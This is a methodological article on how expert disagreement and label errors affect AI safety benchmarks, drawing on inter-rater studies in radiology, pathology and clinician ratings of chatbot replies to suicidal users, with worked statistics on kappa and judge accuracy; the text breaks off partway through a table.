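# Adjudicating Gold Labels for AI Safety Evaluations: Evidence from Medical Imaging

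## What a gold label is and why experts dispute it

A safety benchmark is a collection of test items, often conversations with a chatbot, that researchers use to measure how AI systems behave. Each item's gold label is the verdict that the benchmark treats as correct. On difficult subjects, experts provide these labels, and experts disagree. Adjudication is a second stage in which discussion or a further expert settles the disputed labels. Radiologists and other readers of medical images have faced such disagreements for decades and have studied several ways of handling them, so their results are useful to anyone who builds a safety benchmark.

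In an invented but realistic item, a user tells a chatbot late at night that everyone would have an easier time without them. The chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, which the user turns down. It then asks whether the user is safe tonight, and the user says yes. The chatbot suggests seeing a doctor or a therapist, then continues with a friendly conversation about the user's week. User refusals like this one are a recent concern because safety evaluations have concentrated on whether a chatbot offers a referral at all. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes an audit of 2,550 scripted conversations in which the user kept saying no.

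Three qualified clinicians now mark the chatbot's handling of the refusal as safe, borderline or unsafe. The first marks it safe because nothing in it could hurt the user and it points towards professional help without pretending to be therapy. The second marks it borderline because the advice is generic, and a user who finds it generic may close the window and not ask anyone again. The third marks it unsafe because the chatbot never reminded the user that it is an AI and not a professional, although it cannot know how isolated the user is or what help is within reach. All three judged with care, and psychiatrists gave reasons like these when Jafari, Rust and colleagues interviewed them for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). A benchmark that allows only one label per item still has to record one of the three verdicts.

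### The vocabulary of test accuracy

In medicine, the procedure that produces the labels is called the reference standard. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) define it in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* as the best available way of finding out whether a patient has the condition. The index test is the test whose accuracy researchers want to know. In AI safety work, it is usually an automated judge, a model or classifier that labels AI outputs as safe or unsafe.

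Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of errors, and few reference standards are. A gold label in machine learning is not guaranteed to be correct. It is often an expert's annotation that researchers treat as the truth, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

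Suppose experts and an automated judge have both labelled the same 1,000 replies, with these invented results:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Judge: safe | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that the judge flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe items that it passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe, here 10%. All three figures depend on the experts' labels being correct.

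*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of four language models with those of clinicians. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety, and a rating shared by at least two of them became the gold label. Measured against the clinicians' majority rating, the models' sensitivity for behaviour with a high potential for harm ranged from 77% to 85%. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 judgments. The gold label rests on a two-to-one vote for another 113, a quarter of the total, and the researchers used the psychologist's rating for the one judgment that split three ways.

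### Two uses of the same labels

Researchers use gold labels for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to estimate how often a model behaves unsafely, which is a prevalence. For example, *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, reports that a teen-aware prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, while failures to respond to indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. The other purpose is to measure how accurate an automated judge is, as Bentley and colleagues did.

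Wrong labels affect the two cases differently. Suppose the table's columns show the truth, and the experts mislabel ten unsafe replies as safe and ten safe replies as unsafe. They still count 100 unsafe replies, so the estimated prevalence stays at 10%. But if the judge's errors are independent of the experts', its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 72.5%. This is mainly because the judge correctly passes most of the ten safe replies that the experts labeled unsafe, and each of these now counts as a miss.

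If the experts err in only one direction, passing 50 of the 100 unsafe replies as safe, the measured prevalence halves to 5%. The judge's measured sensitivity stays at 80%, and its measured specificity falls from 95% to 91%. A set of labels can therefore be good enough for evaluating the judge but bad for estimating prevalence.

The two uses meet when researchers employ a judge to estimate a prevalence. In the table the judge flags 12.5% of replies although only 10% are unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Humans label a calibration sample, the sample yields estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and these go into

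prevalence = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the table's numbers, the formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, which is correct. But the correction can be no more accurate than the calibration labels. If the experts passed half of the unsafe replies in the calibration sample, the formula returns 5%, which is the experts' own mistaken figure. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is absent or that a predefined protocol has resolved it, and choosing that protocol is the problem of adjudication.

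### Four sources of disagreement

The right protocol depends on why the experts disagree. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, identify five sources of problems with labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies three for safety labels. One of Harvey's five is recruiting the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI when the task calls for human preferences. Excluding that one, the two lists together give four reasons qualified people can disagree.

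The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip. A rater gets tired, misreads, or labels the wrong thing. Many safety datasets, as Oesterling and colleagues observe, contain both a user's message and the reply but only one label, and a rater asked to judge the reply may judge the whole exchange. Adding raters helps, because independent slips seldom fall on the same item, and so does a second look. But slips need not be the main cause of disagreement. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers label the logical link between two passages, the researchers sorted 300 annotations by the reason for divergence and attributed 11% to annotation error.

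Experts may also disagree because information is missing. The clinicians in the opening example do not know the user's age or history, or whether anyone else is in the house, so each may imagine a different person. Workers in the discourse study had a similar problem because they saw only a sentence or two of the novel on either side of the passage. More context removes this kind of dispute when it is available, and discussion helps if one rater noticed something the others overlooked, but adding raters mostly adds more guesses. Harvey and colleagues suggest reprocessing the data or filtering such items out, but dropping every item the experts could not settle also makes a benchmark easier.

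Experts also dispute labels when a criterion is unclear. If the instructions don't specify whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it is an AI, careful raters will answer differently. In the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used, a missing reminder counts as suboptimal, with low potential for harm, so a clinician who follows the rubric cannot mark the reply as highly harmful on that ground alone. A better rubric removes this kind of dispute, and discussion is useful mainly for finding gaps in the rubric.

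The clinician who wanted the reminder may apply that rubric faithfully and still think it mistaken. This is a difference of values or professional outlook, and none of the usual remedies reliably removes it. Adding raters measures the split more precisely, but the majority still depends on whom the researchers invited. Discussion may end in agreement, but the final label does not show whether anyone was persuaded or just gave in. Oesterling and colleagues concede that these disagreements are hard to separate from those caused by unclear criteria, since tightening a vague policy often means choosing whose values it will follow. The rule about AI reminders is an example of such a choice.

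Annotation managers often treat all four as slips. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded to widespread low agreement by rejecting the annotators' work and declining to pay for it, which cannot help if the instructions were at fault. One inexpensive check is to have the same person label the same item again after some time. A slip should usually disappear on the second reading, while a settled outlook should not. Harvey and colleagues also cite a count in which only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, reported such a test.

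Another option is to ask the raters why they disagreed. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments read in context, classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and allowed for answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective.

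### Procedures for settling a label

In the simplest procedure, several experts label each item without conferring, and the majority label becomes the gold label. Voting cancels random variation between raters but not systematic variation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) draws this distinction in its taxonomy of annotator disagreement.

In arbitration, one further expert, usually a senior one, decides the disputed items alone. This takes little expert time because the arbiter reviews only those items, but it means that the hardest labels in the set reflect one person's judgment.

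In discussion to consensus, the raters confer until they agree on a label. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list panel diagnosis among the methods for evaluating a test when no error-free standard is available. Panel members can show one another what they missed, but a confident member can also sway the rest.

The Delphi method lets experts exchange views anonymously. They rate each item, receive a summary of the group's answers, and rate it again, sometimes over several rounds.

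A latent-class model treats the true label as unobserved and infers it, along with each rater's error rates, from the pattern of agreement across many items, without requiring the raters to reach a consensus. The simplest versions assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one rater's errors don't help predict another's. Two clinicians with the same training could easily violate that assumption.

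### Measuring agreement

Raw percentage agreement looks impressive whenever one label is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. If the earlier table showed the verdicts of two clinicians, they would agree on 935 of 1,000 replies, so p_o = 0.935. By chance, both would say "unsafe" on 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125 of the items and "safe" on 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875, so p_e = 0.80. Kappa is then (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. If one of them had marked every reply safe without reading any, the two would still have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

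Kappa depends on how often raters use each label, as well as how often they agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71–77% agreement between clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if both clinicians marked half the responses undesirable, but 0.19 if both marked a fifth undesirable.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction for chance and works with two or more raters and several kinds of scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The intraclass correlation measures the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or from error.

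High agreement is not evidence that the labels are right because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, annotators can agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way. Detecting a shared misreading requires a source of truth outside the group.

### The comparison with medical imaging

Imaging often has such a source, which is a large part of its value here. The work is also similar, since a radiologist reading a scan and a clinician reading a transcript both apply trained judgment to a record, usually without the person in the room. Positives are rare in both fields. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and likened the search for such conversations to testing for a rare disease. In a million messages at that rate, a classifier as accurate as the judge in the table would catch 400 of 500 real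 cases and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Establishing the truth is also expensive in both fields, whether it takes a biopsy or many hours of specialists' time.

Researchers can check readings of dental X-rays against an outside source of truth, which lets them find errors even when experts agree. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews the detection of inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In one study it cites, two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of teeth. Comparisons with tissue from human cadavers show that a single digital X-ray reveals about 27% of lesions, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, reveals 89%. Two readers who agree that a tooth is healthy may therefore both be wrong. The choice of reference matters just as much for AI systems. Evaluations of one commercial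 platform found a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was people reading the same images, and 47.9% when it was cone-beam CT.

A tumour or an inflamed root exists whatever the people reading the scan think, but whether a chatbot's reply is harmful may depend on the people judging it. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which requires plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. These cells vary gradually from normal to highly abnormal. When two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, Gitau argues, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. Safety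 labels also include some plain facts, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis number and whether the number works.

Medical imaging is likely to be a better guide to disputes where experts made a mistake, lacked information or used a vague criterion than to disputes about values, because researchers can sometimes check the adjudicated label against tissue or a better scan. When experts disagree about values, imaging studies can still show how a procedure moves them towards agreement, but not that the label they agree on is right.

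## How far experts disagree when they label the same cases

Researchers measure how much experts disagree by having several of them label the same cases independently and comparing the results. Radiologists and pathologists have run such studies for decades. AI safety studies of this kind are newer, and most have only two or three raters.

### Scans and biopsies

The US National Cancer Institute set up the Lung Image Database Consortium to give developers a public collection of CT scans for testing software that finds lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007) measured how well the consortium's own radiologists agreed on the first 30 scans. The five radiologists each had at least 15 years' experience. Four of them read each scan, since nobody read scans from their own hospital. They sorted what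 they found into nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules, and other lesions, categories they had helped to define.

Before seeing one another's marks, the radiologists between them marked 71 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more. All four did so for only 24 of these (34%), and only one did for 29 of them. Across all the categories, kappa between pairs of radiologists averaged 0.25 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement came from personal habit. One radiologist marked 73% of the lesions that anybody found in the scans they read, and another marked 32%. The radiologist who marked the most recorded 126 small nodules, while two colleagues reading largely the same scans recorded 21 each. But that radiologist recorded only 26 large nodules, about half as many as the colleague with the highest count. These figures include only lesions that somebody marked, so they don't count agreement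 about the lung tissue that everyone passed over.

Published kappas are higher for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Graders rate each eye photograph on a five-step scale from no disease to proliferative disease. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, cite earlier studies with kappas between 0.40 and 0.65. In their own set of 1,958 photographs, three ophthalmologists reached 0.80 to 0.84. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they measure each ophthalmologist's agreement with a specialist panel's final grades and use a weighted kappa that penalises small disagreements only lightly.

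In a much larger study, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists who read breast biopsies in ordinary practice in eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, using one glass slide per case, which gave 6,900 diagnoses. The gold labels came from three internationally known specialists, who read every case separately and then settled their differences in meetings. The four categories, from least to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (a preinvasive growth in the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

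| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose a more serious category | Chose a less serious category | Panel members' own first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall, but less than half the time for atypia. Of the 27 who read one of the atypia slides, 13 called it atypia, 9 called it benign and 5 called it DCIS. Two of them picked at random would have had about a 35% chance of agreeing. The disagreement matters to the patient, since a diagnosis of DCIS can lead to surgery or radiation.

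The 75% agreement rate depends on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues made atypia 30% of the test set, although it accounts for only 4–10% of biopsies, so agreement on an ordinary caseload would probably be higher. Still, the specialists had trouble with the same slides. When they read separately, all three gave the same diagnosis on 75% of cases. Their first readings matched the final label for atypia 80% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because they chose the final label themselves.

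The pathologists had some sense of when their readings were uncertain. They matched the panel on 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. Asking raters how difficult they found each item therefore takes little effort and helps locate doubtful labels, though it misses many.

### Chatbot replies and medical answers

Jafari and colleagues asked their three psychiatrists to score 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply acknowledges the limits of an AI. They had first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. Even so, the intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for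 active listening, all below the 0.40 that a common convention sets as the upper limit for poor agreement.

Averaging several ratings gives a more reliable score. If one rating has reliability r, the mean of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Over all eight factors together, r was 0.269, which gives a reliability of 0.525 for the mean of three psychiatrists. Reaching 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent reliability, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone. These estimates assume that the extra psychiatrists would differ from one another in the same way as these three. Reaching the threshold would mean only that another panel of the same size would arrive at a similar average. That average may lie midway between two standards, at a position no psychiatrist holds.

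Much of the disagreement came from some psychiatrists scoring more strictly than others. On boundaries, the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.82 and the strictest 2.13, a gap of 1.69 points. On empathy the gap was 1.24 points. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, and so hardly ranked them at all. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, even if no rater reverses another's ranking, though Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low.

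Interviews after the rating linked these scores to the three outlooks behind the verdicts in the opening example. The most lenient psychiatrist gave priority to avoiding harm, and another to getting the user to seek help. The strictest stressed cultural context, gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI, and was surprised how few replies did. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, which adjudication could not reconcile.

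They may well be right about the philosophies, but the boundary scores are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knows how much of the 1.69-point gap would remain if the rubric specified how to score the explicit reminder, as Bentley and colleagues' rubric did. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so there is no direct measure of how consistent each one was. The harm scores are even harder to interpret, because in one place the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, and in another it treats higher harm scores as more harmful.

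Clinicians do not always disagree this much about chatbots. Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of their judgments, the same share as the specialists on the breast pathology panel. Unanimity and intraclass correlation measure different things, so this does not show that Bentley's clinicians were more reliable than the psychiatrists. But it is a reason not to treat the psychiatrists' figures as typical of all safety labels.

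Experts can also disagree on narrower questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 written multiple-choice radiology questions. A board-certified radiologist had labelled each of the 865 answer options for whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm ("high-risk"), whether it directly supported an unsafe decision ("unsafe"), and whether it contradicted the evidence for that question. A second radiologist, who was not board-certified, then relabelled every option under the same written rules without seeing the original labels. The two agreed on 59.8% of options for high-risk, 79.4% for unsafe and 61.7% for contradiction.

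Wind and colleagues also report that the second radiologist confirmed 269 of the first one's 289 high-risk labels. Together with the raw agreement, this is enough to reconstruct the whole table:

| | Second radiologist: high-risk | Second radiologist: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: high-risk | 269 | 20 | 289 |
| First radiologist: not high-risk | 328 | 248 | 576 |
| Total | 597 | 268 | 865 |

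The first radiologist considered 33% of the options high-risk and the second 69%. The kappa for their agreement is about 0.29. Wind and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects experience, but with only one radiologist at each level of experience, it could also reflect how cautious each one is.

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) study "epistemic attacks", in which a user tries to talk a chatbot out of its position by challenging the legitimacy of knowledge, values or identity. Two people labelled the same 30 items according to whether the chatbot held its position, partly gave way or gave way completely. They agreed on whether it gave way at all in 70% of cases, with a kappa of 0.395. Because there were only 30 items, the kappa is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.73. An automated judge agreed with the human labels on these items about as closely as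 the two people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha infer that the main problem is ambiguity in the labels rather than a faulty judge.

These studies all had too few raters to show whether disagreement follows people's backgrounds. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and racial or ethnic groups. Each rater judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. The raters were a crowd rather than a panel of specialists, and a trust and safety expert labelled the conversations separately.

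Agreement within groups varied by race, but the most consistent group depended on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. White raters had the highest share choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial raters, of whom there were only 13, had the lowest. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as a stand-in for experiences that are hard to measure directly. Specialists' labels may not vary with background in the same way, since professional training might weaken such patterns or add its own.

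Aroyo and colleagues treated giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work. A rule like that can remove careless raters, but it would also have nearly excluded the strictest psychiatrist, who gave 92% of replies the same boundary score and could explain exactly why.

### Why kappa falls when positives are rare

It is tempting to rank these studies by their kappas, but kappa also depends on how common the positives are. Take two clinicians who each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, like the automated judge in the earlier example, and whose errors are independent. Both stay exactly as accurate while the share of unsafe replies falls:

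| Unsafe replies | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | One clinician's flags that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 51% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 10% | 88% | 78% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 0.10 | 15% |

Raw agreement goes up because safe replies are easier for these clinicians and there are more of them. Kappa goes down because chance agreement rises even faster. For two equally accurate raters with independent errors, the relation is

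κ = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (f(1 − f)),

where π is the prevalence and f is the share of replies that each rater flags. As unsafe replies become rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero. The denominator does not, because each clinician still flags 5% of the safe replies by mistake. At 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thinking, kappa would be below 0.01.

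Dismissing the low kappa as a statistical quirk and quoting the 90% instead would hide how unreliable a single clinician's flags are when unsafe replies are rare. When 1% of replies are unsafe, most flags are false alarms, and a second clinician confirms only 15% of all flags (last column of the table). If a benchmark drew its unsafe items from one clinician's flags, most of those items would actually be safe replies.

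Wind and colleagues report prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa alongside ordinary kappa because two of their three labels are unevenly distributed. For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted statistic equals twice the raw agreement minus one. In the invented example, it would rise to 0.81 in the bottom row, where the flags are least dependable. Publishing the full two-by-two table is more informative, because readers can use it to calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

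The two radiologists had low agreement on RadSaFE-200's high-risk label, but not because the label was rare. They applied it to 51% of options on average, and the adjusted agreement statistic is 0.20, lower than the ordinary kappa.

### Borderline cases and serious cases

Most disagreements are between neighbouring categories. In the breast study, 1,706 readings differed from the panel's label, and 1,495 of these (88%) were off by one step. Au and Noronha's two annotators disagreed on ten of the 30 items, and chose neighbouring labels for eight of those ten. Krause and colleagues describe retinopathy images that fall between grades, such as one with numerous haemorrhages that could be moderate or severe. The choice between mild and moderate can depend on whether a red dot is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or a small bleed.

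Lung nodules are a partial exception. The radiologists in Armato and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a spot was a nodule at all, and a more precise size limit would not have fixed that. The 3 mm limit could also cause disagreement, since a radiologist who measured 2.9 mm and one who measured 3.1 mm had to choose different categories. But when Armato and colleagues combined the large and small nodules, the share with complete agreement went down.

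The two fields seem to differ on serious cases. The pathologists agreed with the panel most often on invasive cancer, the most serious diagnosis. All four radiologists agreed on 34% of large lung nodules, which are more likely to be malignant than the other lesions, but all four marked only 15% of lesions of any kind. Krause and colleagues did find more disagreement on eyes with referable disease, meaning moderate or worse, but those eyes span three of the five grades, and graders have less to disagree about in a healthy eye.

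Jafari and colleagues report the opposite pattern and call it a paradox. They measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. It was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real but not large. Disagreement did not rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition. It was 0.512 for mild cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones.

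The contrast with pathology arises partly because the labels describe different things. Pathologists label how serious the disease in a biopsy is, whereas the psychiatrists in the study labeled the chatbot's reply, which could be good or bad however serious the user's situation was. A mediocre reply to a suicidal user is therefore a borderline case, even though the stakes are high. The counterpart of invasive cancer would be a reply that openly encourages suicide, and psychiatrists might well agree on how to label that.

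RadSaFE-200 allows a closer comparison because its labels record how dangerous an answer is. The second radiologist confirmed 269 of the first one's 289 high-risk labels (93%), and Wind and colleagues conclude that the two largely agreed on the clearest dangers and differed on borderline options. The 93% somewhat overstates their agreement, because the second radiologist flagged 69% of all options and would have confirmed about 199 of the 289 by chance.

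In a benchmark on suicide or psychosis, many of the contested labels will therefore fall on conversations where a mistake could do the most harm. If the developers drop the items that raters disagree on, they will probably lose more of these conversations than conversations about ADHD.

### Reliable labels can still be wrong

Repeat reading measures reliability, not correctness, because raters can agree on a mistake. If the two clinicians in the worked example made identical errors instead of independent ones, their kappa would be 1 at every prevalence, but each would still miss one in five unsafe replies.

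The imaging and pathology studies have this weakness too. Armato and colleagues had no tissue results for any of the lesions, so a nodule that all four radiologists marked was not necessarily cancer, and the marks were not meant to indicate that it was. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses do. The study cannot show who was right when a pathologist disagreed with the panel on an atypia slide.

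Small panels also provide little evidence about a whole profession. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI. Even if the three had been a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all psychiatrists who take that view would run from 1% to 91%. In fact, Jafari and colleagues chose them for their different specialties and outlooks, which probably increased the disagreement. The lung radiologists probably disagreed less than other radiologists would have, because they had designed their categories together.

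Elmore and colleagues studied 115 pathologists, enough to compare groups of experts as well as individuals. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read twenty or more. If three clinicians label a safety benchmark, its developers cannot tell whether a dissenting label comes from inexperience, unusual skill or a view that half the profession shares.

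## How errors in the labels change measured performance

When an automated judge disagrees with a gold label, researchers count the disagreement as the judge's mistake, even if the label is wrong. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) give a medical example in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*. Of 200 people, 100 have a disease. The reference standard detects 80 of them, with no false positives, so it labels the other 20 sick people as healthy. A new test detects 95 of the 100, also with no false positives, and those 95 include 19 of the 20 that the reference standard missed. Measured against the reference standard, these 19 correct results count as false positives, so the new test's specificity appears to be 101 out of 120, or 84%, when it is actually 100%.

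Researchers discarded an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, because its specificity measured against bacterial culture was only 73%. Lim and colleagues reanalysed the data with a latent-class model and estimated that culture finds only about 62% of cases and that the antibody test's specificity is about 95%.

### Scoring a judge against imperfect labels

The size of the distortion depends on the prevalence and on the true sensitivity and specificity of both the judge and the labels. It is simple to calculate if the judge's errors are independent of the labels' errors.

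Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 replies are truly unsafe. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the labels have 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Replies | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe, labelled unsafe | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Truly unsafe, labelled safe | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Truly safe, labelled unsafe | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| Truly safe, labelled safe | 8,820 | 441 | 8,379 |

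The benchmark's developers can score the judge only against the labels. The judge flagged 729 of the 980 replies labelled "unsafe" and passed 8,399 of the 9,020 labelled "safe", so the developers conclude that its sensitivity is 74% and its specificity is 93%. But 171 of its 251 apparent misses are safe replies that it was right to pass, and 180 of its 621 apparent false alarms are unsafe replies that the labellers overlooked.

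In general, with π for the prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and the subscripts J and L for the judge and the labels:

apparent sensitivity = [π·Se_J·Se_L + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_J)(1 − Sp_L)] / [π·Se_L + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_L)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − π)·Sp_J·Sp_L + π(1 − Se_J)(1 − Se_L)] / [(1 − π)·Sp_L + π(1 − Se_L)]

The apparent sensitivity is a weighted average. In the example, 82% of the "unsafe" labels are correct, and on those replies the judge flags 90%. The other 18% are really safe, and there it flags only 5%. The average is 74%. The weights depend heavily on prevalence:

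| Truly unsafe replies | "Unsafe" labels that are correct | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 93% |
| 1% | 29% | 29% | 95% |

Neither the judge's true error rates nor the labellers' error rates change between these rows. When unsafe replies are common, the labellers' misses lower the judge's measured specificity. When unsafe replies are rare, the labellers' false alarms lower its measured sensitivity, and a false-alarm rate of 2% is enough to badly distort the result. Even a flawless judge would have a measured sensitivity of only 82% at 10% prevalence and 29% at 1%, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

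### Random noise and forced verdicts

McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated the effect of label errors in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*. They generated 200 patients, half of them with the condition, and flipped 5% of the reference labels at random. The simulated test's measured sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9% and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%, close to the calculated values of 92.9% and 80.9%. They also calculated that, with 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect test would fail a trial requiring 99% sensitivity more than 99.999% of the time.

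McHugh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real trial of a test that separates sepsis from inflammation without infection. Three physicians independently diagnosed each of 447 intensive-care patients from their records. The researchers measured the test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. They assumed that the labels of the clearest cases were correct, added random errors to those labels, and compared the resulting AUC with the test's actual AUC on larger groups.

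| Patients | Estimated label error | Observed AUC | AUC predicted from added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 on whom the panel and the treating hospital all agreed | 0% (assumed) | 0.887 | – |
| 410 with a majority diagnosis | 4.8% | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| All 447, each forced to a yes or no | 7.5% | 0.818 | 0.815 |

The predictions fit well. For the 93 patients with pneumonia or a similar infection, on whom all three physicians agreed only 48% of the time, the predicted AUC was also close to the observed one (0.68 versus 0.67).

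The fit does not prove that bad labels caused the whole decline. Patients whose diagnosis physicians disagree on may also be harder for the test, which would lower the AUC even with perfect labels. McHugh and colleagues point out that the test did about as well on pneumonia patients with a unanimous diagnosis (0.87) as on clear cases generally. But there were only 45 of those patients, the interval is 0.71 to 1.00, and they are the easy pneumonia cases. Immunexpress, the test's developer, employed some of the researchers and benefits if readers attribute the decline to the labels.

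A panel can introduce error even when its reasoning is correct. *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, Jenniskens's doctoral thesis from Utrecht, simulated panels that had to answer yes or no for every patient. In the worked example, 400 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The panel sees the results of a weaker test (80% sensitivity and specificity) and a stronger one (90% for both), calculates the exact probability of disease, and diagnoses it when that probability is at least 50%.

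| Weaker test | Stronger test | Patients | Probability of disease | Panel's verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 300 | 96% | Disease | 12 |
| − | + | 120 | 60% | Disease | 48 |
| + | − | 140 | 23% | No disease | 32 |
| − | − | 440 | 2% | No disease | 8 |

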